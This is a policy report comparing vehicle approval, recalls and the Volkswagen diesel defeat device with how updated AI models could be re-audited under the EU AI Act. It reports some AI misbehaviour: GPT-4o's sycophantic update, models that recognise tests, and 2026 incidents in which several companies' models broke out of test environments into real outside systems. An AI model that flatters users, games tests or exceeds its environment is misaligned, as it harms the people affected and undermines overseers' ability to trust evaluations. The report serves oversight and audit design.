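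A manufacturer can make many updates without contacting the authority that approved the vehicle type. But it must notify the authority if a modification affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the documents that the regulation requires. The authority can accept that the approval still covers the vehicle, or ask for a new test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. The manufacturer must also report any change that affects the certificate for its update management system.

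The manufacturer still makes the first judgement about its own update, as an AI provider does under the AI Act, but here an outside examiner has already assessed how it makes that judgement. For each update, the manufacturer must also record the purpose, the systems affected and whether it asked for approval. An authority can later check these records for updates that the manufacturer should have submitted for approval.

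The regulation also requires manufacturers to be able to tell users, before an update, what it is for and how it will change the car's functions. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Many customers of hosted models have neither protection.

One authority may certify a manufacturer's procedures while another approves its cars. In March 2026 Germany reported that this split had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed that the same authority should issue both the certificate and the approval. The United Kingdom replied that a management system covers the manufacturer's whole organisation, so the rule would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. Both papers are on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. AI could have the same problem if one body certified a provider's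 management system and another tested its models, and neither saw the other's findings.

### What an inspector can read

Regulation No. 156 also introduced a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Regulation No. 79 covers steering, for example, so the R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's steering approval. One car can have several such numbers.

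An inspector must be able to read the RXSWIN through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the car does not store one, the inspector must be able to read the software versions there instead, and the manufacturer must tell the authority which approvals those versions belong to. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software behind each RXSWIN before and after every update, including checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file to show whether anyone has altered it. The manufacturer must be able to give this information to authorities and testing laboratories for periodic inspections and other purposes.

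Since 2015, German engineers have connected an adapter to the diagnostic port during the main inspection, mainly to query electronic safety systems. The adapter makes it technically possible to read the software version, but engineers need the manufacturer's register to check whether it is the right one. The TÜV-Verband is still asking for software versions to become part of the inspection, which suggests that engineers do not yet routinely check versions against the register.

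Even a correct RXSWIN does not prove that the software is unchanged. The manufacturer has to change the number only when an update leads to an extended or new type approval. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that an update does not affect an approval, the number stays the same, and an engineer who reads only the number will not notice the mistake.

UN working groups are still deciding how to apply the RXSWIN, a software identification number, to cars already on the road. A question paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the revised regulation as requiring an RXSWIN for every type approval assessed during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. In May 2026 the groups were also considering a proposal to let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones. Type approval has traditionally dealt with cars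 as they leave the factory, but the same model can now have several approved states at once.

A similar number for hosted models would let an auditor check whether a customer is still using the audited version. But the number should change with every change to the weights, filters or default settings, and a separate entry could record which approval covers that version. If the number changed only when the provider considered a change important, auditors would miss much of the version drift.

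### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, goes further than the UN regulation by letting manufacturers obtain approval for some important changes before they make them. The FDA suggested this for AI in a 2019 discussion paper. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. Later changes that follow the plan do not need a new application.

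*Marktzugang von kontinuierlich-lernenden KI-Systemen in der Medizin* (Prinz, Schreitmüller and Handorn, 2023), a proposal published by the German technology association VDE, explains the plan's three parts and uses an invented product to show how a similar plan could work in Europe. The product is an AI system that examines brain scans in an emergency department and flags for a radiologist's review any scan that may show a blockage in a large blood vessel. The table combines the FDA's structure with this example.

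| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | In the brain-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and how it will alter the device's characteristics or performance | In the first six months on the market, the model will also learn from images made by a second manufacturer's scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will make each change, and how it will test the result | Criteria for acceptable images, radiologists who check them for blockages, minimum performance values and an automatic alarm |
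| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | The model should work on a wider range of images, and its intended purpose stays the same |

Prinz and colleagues' outline of a plan, based on a 2023 FDA draft, shows how much detail the protocol needs. The manufacturer names the people responsible for data, retraining, testing and release. It states how often it will retrain the model and which results will prompt a fuller test. It must also keep the test data separate from the training data, because a model that has already seen the test cases can score well without having learned anything useful. The outline also covers how the planned changes might interact, as a new wheel and a lowered suspension can on a car.

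The manufacturer also says whether each update will be global, giving all hospitals the same version, or local, creating different versions for particular groups of patients. An auditor examining a device with local updates would need results for each version.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. It helps nurses and other staff without specialist training to take ultrasound pictures of the heart. Its maker, Caption Health, could use the plan to improve the software without applying again for each change the plan covered.

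Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. By then the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices, most of them with fixed models. In its final guidance, published in December 2024, the FDA kept the three parts and asked manufacturers to describe specific changes they can test rather than make a general promise to improve the device.

US law also limits how far approved changes can carry over to other products. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare their device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan. Otherwise a series of small changes could move the standard for a whole class of devices.

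### Advance approval in Europe

The association of German notified bodies for medical devices took a stricter view in a questionnaire that Prinz and colleagues quote. It considers an AI system certifiable in principle if the system stops learning before it goes into use, but not if it keeps learning, because an assessor must test a defined state. Existing guidance on changes leads to a similar result, because a change to an algorithm counts as significant if it affects diagnosis or treatment, and a device that kept learning would therefore need repeated assessments.

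Prinz and colleagues propose an "anticipatory" conformity assessment to solve this. The notified body would assess the planned changes together with the original device. In their example, the body finds that training on images from the second scanner is a significant change that would normally require a new assessment. It approves the change anyway because it considers the risk controls sufficient. The manufacturer would need a new assessment if it later used images from an age group that the plan did not mention.

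They argue that current EU medical device law already allows changes to be approved in advance. The law requires software to produce repeatable results, which they take to mean repeatable between changes. If the rule required software never to change, even a security update would break it. They add that reassessment is meant to examine the risks of a change, and that a notified body can do this in advance.

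The first argument is convincing, but it shows only that software may change. The second depends on whether the notified body can judge the risks before the new model exists. In the brain-scan example it probably can, because the plan names a single new source of images. Even there, the automatic alarm works only if somebody keeps checking the model's answers. If radiologists stopped reviewing scans that the model had passed as normal, the manufacturer would not learn about the blockages the model had missed.

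The AI Act contains an exemption with a similar purpose for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Under Article 43(4), changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that documentation to describe in detail the changes to the system and its performance, and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

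Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn, but the general definition of a substantial modification also exempts foreseen changes. A company that retrains its recruitment tool four times a year can therefore try to rely on the definition, even if the tool learns nothing between releases. The company might write only "we will retrain the model every quarter" in its documentation. It would then have foreseen the retraining, but not described the effect on applicants or set a limit on that effect. Authorities should require as much detail from this company as Annex IV does for pre-determined changes.

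Medical devices must also comply with EU medical device law. A change to the brain-scan system could qualify for the AI Act's exemption and still need the notified body's approval under that law if it might affect the device's safety or performance. Advance approval will save the manufacturer little work unless the notified body accepts the same plan under both laws.

### A wheel and a model that does not exist yet

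A wheel's approval also covers wheels the factory has not made yet, but these are copies of a design an expert has tested. Approval of a retraining plan covers future models with different weights and possibly different behaviour. Nobody can examine these models when the authority approves the plan, because they have not been trained yet, and the data for training them may not exist.

Regulation No. 156 is a closer comparison because it also deals with future software, but it requires a car manufacturer to return to the authority when an update affects an approved function. The FDA's plan is useful because it covers changes that would otherwise need a new application. It gives the manufacturer more freedom than a parts approval or a certified update procedure.

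The argument for such plans is that the authority approves limits and tests, and each new model must pass the tests before anyone uses it. This is stricter in one respect than how wheels are treated, since a factory does not put every wheel through the tests that the original design had to pass. The argument is sound as long as the tests measure what matters and a poor model is unlikely to pass them.

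Luck becomes a problem when a manufacturer tests many models. Suppose a plan requires a model to find at least 90 percent of blockages in 200 scans that contain one, which means at least 180. A model that finds only 87 percent in the long run will still reach 180 about 12 percent of the time. If the manufacturer trains twelve such models and tests each on new scans, the probability that at least one passes is:

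1 − (1 − 0.12)¹² ≈ 0.78

With twelve attempts, the manufacturer would have a 78 percent chance of being able to release a model that misses the standard. A wheel manufacturer could also repeat a failed test, but it cannot produce a new design overnight at almost no cost. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark as attempts increase, and the manufacturer should have to record the failed models.

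Tests also miss any property that the plan leaves out. For example, under a plan based on Google's published comparison of Gemini 3.7 Flash with its successor, the new model would have passed without a test for bias.

A model can pass every test and still cause the update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe, so Prinz and colleagues usefully include communication with users in their outline.

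### Who draws the limits

The provider writes the plan, so it has an incentive to set wide limits. If a recruitment tool is 90 percent accurate at its first assessment and the plan allows any retrained version with at least 75 percent accuracy, the provider can release a much worse tool without a new assessment. The plan might also permit training on "relevant applicant data", which could include video recordings or data from another country.

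An outside reviewer can refuse a plan for future changes. The FDA reviews these plans for medical devices in the United States, and a notified body would do so under Prinz and colleagues' proposal. Most stand-alone high-risk systems under the AI Act have no such reviewer, so the same company can write the limits, approve them and decide whether a new version stays within them. A market surveillance authority can intervene later, but only if it learns that something is wrong.

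The states found too many faulty parts certificates, even though testing organisations had issued them rather than the manufacturers. The KBA can now revoke a part's approval when it discovers a problem. An AI authority would need the same power over change control plans, including those that providers had approved themselves. If it revoked a plan, the current model could stay in service, but the next version would need a full assessment.

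The limits can be as narrow as those in the wheel report. A plan for the recruitment tool could name the permitted data sources and the jobs the tool may rank applicants for. It could set a minimum accuracy close to the 90 percent originally measured and a minimum impact ratio for each group, and it could expire after a year or a fixed number of releases. The provider would also have to keep the test results for every version, just as a driver must carry the papers for a modified car. If the provider could not produce them, the authority could treat the release as a change outside the plan.

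## Defects, incidents and recalls

A defect present in a product from the start involves no modification and may be dangerous long before the next inspection, so somebody has to notice and report it. n-tv's *VW und Audi müssen fast eine Million Fahrzeuge zurückrufen* (2026) reported that Volkswagen and Audi had to recall almost a million vehicles in September 2026 because a bolt could break and disable the steering. Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Tochter Skoda ruft mehr als eine Million Fahrzeuge zurück* (2026) reported that their sister brand Skoda recalled more than a million a week later.

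### From one report to a whole series

A recall usually starts with a report. The KBA says that manufacturers must inform it if there are signs that their products endanger people, and that it also hears about defects from consumers, other authorities, insurers and the media. Since January 2023 drivers have been able to report defects through an online form, as a report for vzbv had recommended.

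The KBA also buys or borrows products to test. In 2023 it carried out 552 checks on vehicles, parts and other equipment and objected to 191 of the products, according to its *Marktüberwachungsbericht 2023* (2024). Although the KBA has its own test centre, 140 of those objections, nearly three quarters, followed from defects that manufacturers had reported themselves.

If the KBA confirms a serious danger or a breach of the rules, it calls on the manufacturer to recall the product. It can also ban sales or order the product's destruction. It seldom has to do either, since safety recalls are usually voluntary, as the Bundestag's *Fahrzeugrückrufe im Jahr 2015* notes. The KBA's *Codex for the Execution of Recall Campaigns* describes the standard procedure without adding legal duties. Noerr's *New edition of the Vehicle Recall Code* (2025) dates the latest revision to April 2025 and explains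 how manufacturers obtain owners' details from the central vehicle register.

Owners receive a letter asking them to take the car to a garage. If an owner ignores several letters, the KBA can notify the local registration office, which can ban the car from the road. The register does not show who has fitted a defective accessory, so the KBA publishes a warning instead, as its *Product Warnings* explains.

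Manufacturers recalled about 1.78 million vehicles in Germany in 2025, according to Autohaus' *Bilanz für 2025* (2026). That was 37 percent fewer than in 2024, but the number of recall campaigns reached a five-year high, as Autohaus' *KBA-Statistik* reports. The ADAC counted 532 campaigns, up from 185 in 2010, according to Auto-Medienportal. More campaigns can mean worse cars or better reporting, so the count alone is weak evidence about safety.

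The authorities took 155,000 vehicles out of service in 2024 and 74,000 in 2025, according to 24.ae's *ألمانيا تستدعي مليوناً و800 ألف سيارة بسبب عيوب فنية*. Owners who ignore recall letters risk a ban, so these figures suggest that many cars go unrepaired even when the authority has their owners' names and addresses.

### Inspection after damage

Under the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health, the operator of a lift or boiler must report any accident that kills or seriously injures someone, and any damage in which a component or safety device failed, even if nobody was hurt. The state authority can then order an extraordinary inspection of that installation without waiting for the next regular one.

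The authority can also demand an expert assessment of what happened. The assessor has to establish the cause, whether the equipment was in proper condition, whether it is safe after the repair, and whether the event revealed a need for different or additional precautions. If a lift's brake fails because of a worn lining, the findings may concern only that lift, whereas a design fault would affect every lift with the same model of brake.

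An accident does not automatically trigger an inspection of a private car. The registration authority can demand an expert's report if it has reason to think the car no longer meets the rules, but it first has to learn of the damage.

### The Volkswagen diesel case

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars while driving them on American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reported that one of them, a Volkswagen Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another, a Volkswagen Passat, emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. Both had met the limit in the laboratory.

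Volkswagen blamed the high road emissions on technical problems and offered American owners a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator then repeated the road measurements and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the real cause, which was engine software that recognised laboratory tests from signals such as speed, steering-wheel position and running time. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. AI models can also recognise tests, as a later section discusses.

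On 15 October 2015 the KBA ordered the recall of 2.4 million cars in Germany. It left their type approvals in force but required Volkswagen to remove the illegal software. Volkswagen wrote new software for each group of models, and the KBA tested and approved it before garages could install it. Most cars needed nothing else, but those with the 1.6-litre engine also received a small part in the air intake.

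The main inspection had missed the fraud for years because its exhaust test for diesel cars measured smoke but not nitrogen oxides. Until the end of 2017, engineers could skip the measurement at the exhaust pipe on newer cars if the car's own diagnostic system reported no fault. The Volkswagens reported none because their software was working as its programmers intended. More frequent inspections would not have helped, because repeating a test that cannot detect a defect does not make the defect detectable.

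The main inspection became useful once engineers knew what to look for. *Hier kann nicht gemogelt werden* (autoservicepraxis, 2019) describes how engineers used the diagnostic adapter to check whether a car had received the compulsory update. According to press reports cited in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 18/13056*, a car without the update would have a significant defect and get no sticker. The main inspection has therefore checked for at least one recall, but that does not mean engineers look up every open recall on every car. According to the KBA, the sanction for owners who ignore a recall is a ban by the registration office.

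With the new software, one of the emission controls in some cars worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C. The European Court of Justice held in July 2022 that such a temperature window was in principle also a prohibited defeat device. In February 2023 the administrative court in Schleswig ruled that the KBA, which had examined the update, should not have approved it for one Golf model.

The emissions case shows why an AI re-audit should not test a repair only for the fault that prompted it. The Californian road measurements are a better model, because the regulator used them to check independently whether the first repair worked in normal use. The KBA now varies temperatures and driving cycles in its own emission tests, partly to make them harder for a cheat to predict.

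### What the AI Act requires after an incident

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
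- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but must report sooner if it has established a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed periods for these reports, including one for cyberattacks.

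| Event | High-risk system, under the Act | Most advanced general-purpose models, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The Act's definition excludes near misses because it requires harm to occur. If a hospital's alarm system fails but a nurse notices the patient's condition in time, the provider may have nothing to report. The rule for lifts is stricter, since a failed safety device is reportable even if no one is harmed.

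After an incident, the provider has to investigate and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A developer's first instinct may be to replace the model, so a provider that switches to an older version should keep the faulty version's weights, instructions and settings as evidence.

Article 20 also covers faults that have not yet hurt anyone. If a provider has reason to think its system does not meet the requirements, it must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its customers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also tell the authority and any notified body that certified it. Under the Act, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall applies to systems customers already have and includes switching them off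 remotely. The authority can order a withdrawal or a recall, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate.

Companies that use a high-risk system must also suspend it if they think it presents such a risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authority. All these duties for high-risk systems depend on the postponed rules, so they will have little practical effect before December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

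The Act requires a new conformity assessment after an incident only if the correction is a substantial modification. In most cases the provider judges that itself, so it may investigate the incident, correct the system and decide that nobody else needs to examine the result.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, which AI researchers call sycophancy. More seriously, the model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, then on 28 April began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

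OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal weakened another that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update gave good results, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test and trial results were good, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

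The German exhaust test had a similar gap, since it measured smoke when the problem was nitrogen oxides. OpenAI's case, however, involved no deception, and its trial was worse than uninformative because it counted users' approval as a sign of quality when the model's fault was sycophancy.

OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was not numerical. A re-audit after an incident should likewise add tests for the fault and consider non-numerical evidence, because a faulty version will probably pass again if the auditor only repeats the tests it passed before.

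The rollback also shows the value of keeping an earlier approved version. OpenAI could return to a model that millions of people had already used, whereas Volkswagen had no clean version to restore and had to develop one. However, OpenAI's earlier model was known to be better only in the behavior that had prompted the complaints.

### Models that left their test environments

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but the test environments were misconfigured and connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt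 at concealment in these four cases.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

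Anthropic's review suggests two separate repairs, one to the network settings and one to the model. Correcting the network settings would keep the next model inside the test environment, but it would not make the model more careful if it met a real system elsewhere. An auditor would therefore have to examine both the containment and the model, and might need different specialists for each. If customers already use the same model as an agent with internet access, examining the model is more urgent.

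These incidents happened during testing, which complicates how the EU's AI Act applies to them. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts the tests outside the Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. However, its definition of such testing assumes that the developer chose to test outside a simulation.

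The exemption covers only activity before release, so it is weaker if the model was already on the market. It also makes little sense as a limit on re-audits, because a boiler that explodes during its first pressure test can kill people just as one in regular use can, and inspectors can learn just as much about the design from the explosion.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg (December 2026). Until it does, the published findings about the causes of incidents come mainly from the developers. Manufacturers also report most of the defects the KBA acts on, but the KBA can check their reports by testing cars on its own track.

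### Calling a model back

A provider can withdraw a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas a carmaker must trace owners, send reminders and arrange garage appointments, and owners can still ignore the recall. OpenAI replaced its faulty update in about a day, while the Volkswagen recall took years.

A fast recall disrupts customers who depend on the model, such as a hospital that uses it to sort emergency patients. They need a fallback they have already tested, such as an earlier version or a manual procedure. For less urgent faults, it may be better to follow the German grades of defect by setting a deadline for repair and allowing continued use under restrictions.

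Copies of a model on customers' own computers are harder to reach. If the provider knows who bought them, it can write to each customer as a car manufacturer does. With open weights, which anyone can download, there may be no list of users. The developer can remove the files and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete or stop sharing old copies. Many of the copies in use will also be fine-tuned versions under other names.

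The closest German precedent is the KBA's public warning about accessory parts. Such a warning reaches only careful owners. An AI authority could do better for high-risk systems, because the Act requires providers to register many of them in an EU database. If each entry had to name the underlying model and version, the authority could find registered products built on a faulty open model and order their providers to test or replace the model. It still could not find private or unregistered uses. Developers therefore need to examine open weights more thoroughly before release, when they can still decide not to publish them.

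### Harm that nobody reports

People can notice some defects from their own experience. A driver knows when the steering fails, and OpenAI heard about ChatGPT's flattery within days because it was obvious to individual users. Biased decisions are harder to notice because each person usually sees only one result. In Facchini's simulated venture fund, a founder from Utah could not have known that a Harvard graduate with the same pitch would have received more.

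Suppose a recruitment tool should select men and women at the same rate, but selects 40 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women. Four in every hundred women who apply lose a place on the shortlist because of this defect, and none of them can tell that it affected her. A standard statistical test would need about 2,300 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so a large employer could find it in its records but an individual applicant could not.

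Such a difference may breach anti-discrimination law and so count as a serious incident under the AI Act. But the reporting period starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a provider that never compares the groups may never become aware of it. An incident trigger therefore depends on routine monitoring. For the same reason, a low number of reports is weak evidence that a system is fair.

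### One version or every related model

A manufacturer that finds a faulty bolt can look up which cars contain it. Volkswagen's steering recall covered several brands because they shared a part. AI models can share training data, starting weights or a method of rewarding good answers, and a fault in any of these can affect models with different names. A re-audit limited to the version involved in the incident could miss the other affected models.

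Shared training does not prove a shared defect, though, because later training can remove a model's fault, hide it or make it worse. The elite premium that Facchini measured, for example, could change in size and form even between a model and its successor. Bolts from a bad batch at least have the same manufacturing history when they leave the factory. Withdrawing every related model after one incident would remove many that work properly.

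A better rule would require a full re-audit of the version involved and a short test of related models for the specific fault. Any related model that failed the test would also need a full re-audit. The cause of the fault determines which models count as related.

| Likely source of the fault | Models or systems to test |
|---|---|
| Instructions, tools or filters | Systems with the same instructions, tools or filters |
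| Fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model and later versions built from it |
| Training data or reward signal | Every model trained with it, even if the weights are separate |
| Still unknown | All close relatives, until the investigation finds the cause |

In the GPT-4o case, this would have meant testing for sycophancy in every model trained with the thumbs-up signal, including later models with new names. After the 2026 incidents, it would mean testing whether a developer's other agents also ignore signs that a supposed simulation is real. Other developers' models could be given the same test, but the reason would be the similar incidents at those companies, not shared training.

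The rule would require providers to record which models descend from which, and what data and reward signals each one used. It would also make reporting a fault more expensive for a provider with many related models, which might then be slower to report one. An AI authority should take that risk seriously, since the KBA learns of so many defects from manufacturers. Keeping the first test of each related model short would reduce the cost of reporting, and a heavy fine for concealing an incident would discourage providers from hiding faults.

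## Testing whether an updated model has become worse

A vehicle inspector checks each part on a list against a fixed limit, such as a minimum tread depth of 1.6 millimetres for tyres. The limits are the same for every car, so the inspector doesn't need to know how the car performed two years ago. An auditor who examines an updated model usually has no such list or limits.

### A list for a model

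An auditor cannot check a model one part at a time, because each answer depends on a huge number of weights together. Auditors also cannot test every possible input because there are far too many, as Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues noted in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), a white paper from Germany's information security office, the TÜV-Verband and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. They thought that auditors could largely use existing methods to examine a system's records and risk management, but that methods for testing its safety and robustness still needed research.

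Face and fingerprint recognition comes closest to having a fixed limit like the one for tire tread. Standards for these systems cap the false acceptance rate, which is how often the system lets in a person it should reject. But Berghoff and colleagues warn that a system with a low measured rate may still accept an image that an attacker has manipulated.

For most AI systems, inspectors would have to check a list of behaviours instead of a list of parts. The list for a recruitment tool could include its accuracy on recorded applications, the impact ratio for each group, and every fault that caused an earlier incident. Each item needs test cases, a measure and a limit. Where no law sets a limit, the previous version's result on the same cases is the obvious standard.

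Both versions must take the same test under the same conditions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable because the test data and grading change. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's results on a health test after launch because it had configured the test wrongly. Readers also need to know how many items a test contains. Two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) complained that the system card did not give this number for an internal test for made-up statements.

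### Why an average hides new errors

Suppose an auditor gives both versions of a recruitment tool the same 10,000 applications. Each version must decide which applicants are qualified, and the auditor knows the right answers.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,880 | 120 |
| Old version wrong | 180 | 820 |

The update corrects 180 old errors but introduces 120 regressions, cases that the previous version got right and the new version gets wrong. Accuracy still rises from 90.0 to 90.6 percent.

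If these regressions and the corrections are spread evenly, a group of 500 applicants will have about six regressions and nine corrections. But overall accuracy would be the same if all 120 regressions fell in one such group, such as applicants over 60, and all the corrections fell elsewhere. Accuracy would then fall by 24 points for the older applicants and rise by 1.9 points for everyone else.

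Only the 300 applications on which the versions disagree can affect the comparison. On the other 9,700 they give the same answer, so they are either both right or both wrong, and the difference in accuracy is zero. Those 9,700 still matter for judging whether the tool is good enough. If there are more than two possible answers, the versions can also disagree and both be wrong, which doesn't affect the difference in accuracy either.

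The auditor can also use the disagreements to test whether the improvement could be luck. If the update made no real difference, each of the 300 would be as likely to go one way as the other. A split at least as uneven as 180 to 120 would then occur less than once in a thousand tries. Quinn McNemar published this test in 1947. If the auditor had instead tested each version on its own set of 10,000 applications, chance alone would produce a difference of 0.6 points or more about 15 percent of the time.

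An auditor should choose the groups before looking at the results, because anyone who searches enough groups will find one that appears to have got worse by chance.

Averaging across different properties hides losses in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of its alignment measures, which test whether a model behaves as intended. But Sonnet 5 was slightly easier to mislead with harmful system instructions, and it discouraged users or moralised to them somewhat more often. A single combined score could have shown only the improvement.

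### A verdict from the disagreements

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns this observation into a method for deciding whether to release an update. It requires:

- the old and new versions, both running on the same stream of real requests
- a tolerance, meaning the largest acceptable fall in accuracy, such as one percentage point
- an acceptable risk of a wrong verdict, such as 5 percent
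- somebody who can supply the right answer, or "label", when asked

The method first counts how often the versions disagree, which requires no labels. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If that share is reliably below one percent, the update gets its certificate immediately. In the recruitment example it is 3 percent, so the method would have to continue.

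It then picks some of the disagreements at random and asks for the right answers. It may pick suspicious-looking cases more often if it gives them correspondingly less weight. As results arrive, it calculates a range for the true change in accuracy. It stops with a "no regression" certificate once the range excludes losses of one point or more, or with an alarm once the range contains only losses. Until then it continues. A certified update may therefore still be slightly less accurate than its predecessor.

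Auditors who repeatedly check an ordinary statistical test and stop when they like the result will be wrong more often than the test's stated error rate. Balachandran uses wider confidence intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results, so the auditor can stop as soon as there is enough evidence.

He tried the method on 785 pairs of old and new models, using recorded data. With a tolerance of one point, 56 percent of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Another 163 audits had too many disagreements to finish without labels and needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the auditor labelled every case. In the main test, the method caught 651 of 660 updates that had lost at least two points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

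The trials also show that an engineer's description of an update does not reliably predict its effect. Storing a model's weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, barely changed accuracy. Another way of compressing the model, which an engineer might consider equally routine, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

For a series of updates, the auditor can divide a total risk of error among the audits. If the total is 5 percent, the first audit might get 3 percent, the second 0.76 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent. These shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 5 percent, so the probability that any certificate in the series is false is at most 5 percent, however many updates follow. Later audits need only moderately more labels.

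But a model can still become much worse over a series of updates even if every certificate is correct, because losses within the tolerance add up. The updated model therefore still has to be compared with the version originally audited, and somebody has to keep that version in working order.

Balachandran also describes a separate verdict for each group, which would expose the harm to the older applicants. In his tests, these verdicts identified 89 percent of the groups whose results he had deliberately made worse, but they cannot identify a group that nobody thought to define.

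The method also has practical limits. Customers of a hosted model can lose access to the old version before the comparison is finished. The correct answers may not be known yet, as with recent bank loans. Auditors can't select cases based on user complaints, because that would bias the sample. The method is also less reliable when the inputs shift abruptly. In simulated bursts of drift, its range missed the true value in 15.9 percent of trials instead of the intended 5 percent, though restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced this to 6.5 percent.

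The guarantee mainly suits systems that choose from a set of answers, such as "qualified" or "not qualified". It does not cover the quality of a chatbot's free text. Balachandran tested language models only on sorting texts into categories, and the largest had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Retraining can fail by chance

In some of those language-model tests, the new version was measurably worse even though the developer had changed only the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) measured how often an unlucky seed ruins a model. The paper uses "recipe" for everything that determines the result of training apart from chance, including the data.

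Choi and colleagues fine-tuned each of nine language models on four amounts of data, which made 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times with different seeds, for a total of 2,124 runs. Each run was meant to produce a detector of made-up answers to questions. Guessing would score 50 percent, and they counted a run as a failure if it scored below 70. They would accept a recipe that failed in up to one run in ten.

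An auditor who approved every recipe with an average score of at least 70 percent would have approved 27 of the 36, including 15 that failed in more than one run in ten. One recipe averaged 88 percent, but almost none of its runs scored near that. Most of its 59 runs reached about 97 percent, while 12 fell below 70 percent, some of them close to what guessing would score. A detector from a failed run may flag nothing, which its users could easily take to mean that there was nothing to find.

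Choi and colleagues also looked at 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Four had no model card, the document that describes a model to its users. None of the other 296 cards included a failure rate, and only three included results from more than one run.

A short calculation shows how many successful runs an auditor would need to see. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is:

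(1 − p)ⁿ

After n successes, an auditor can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a perfect series less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate that remains possible is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 58 | 5.03% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
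| 299 | 1.0% |

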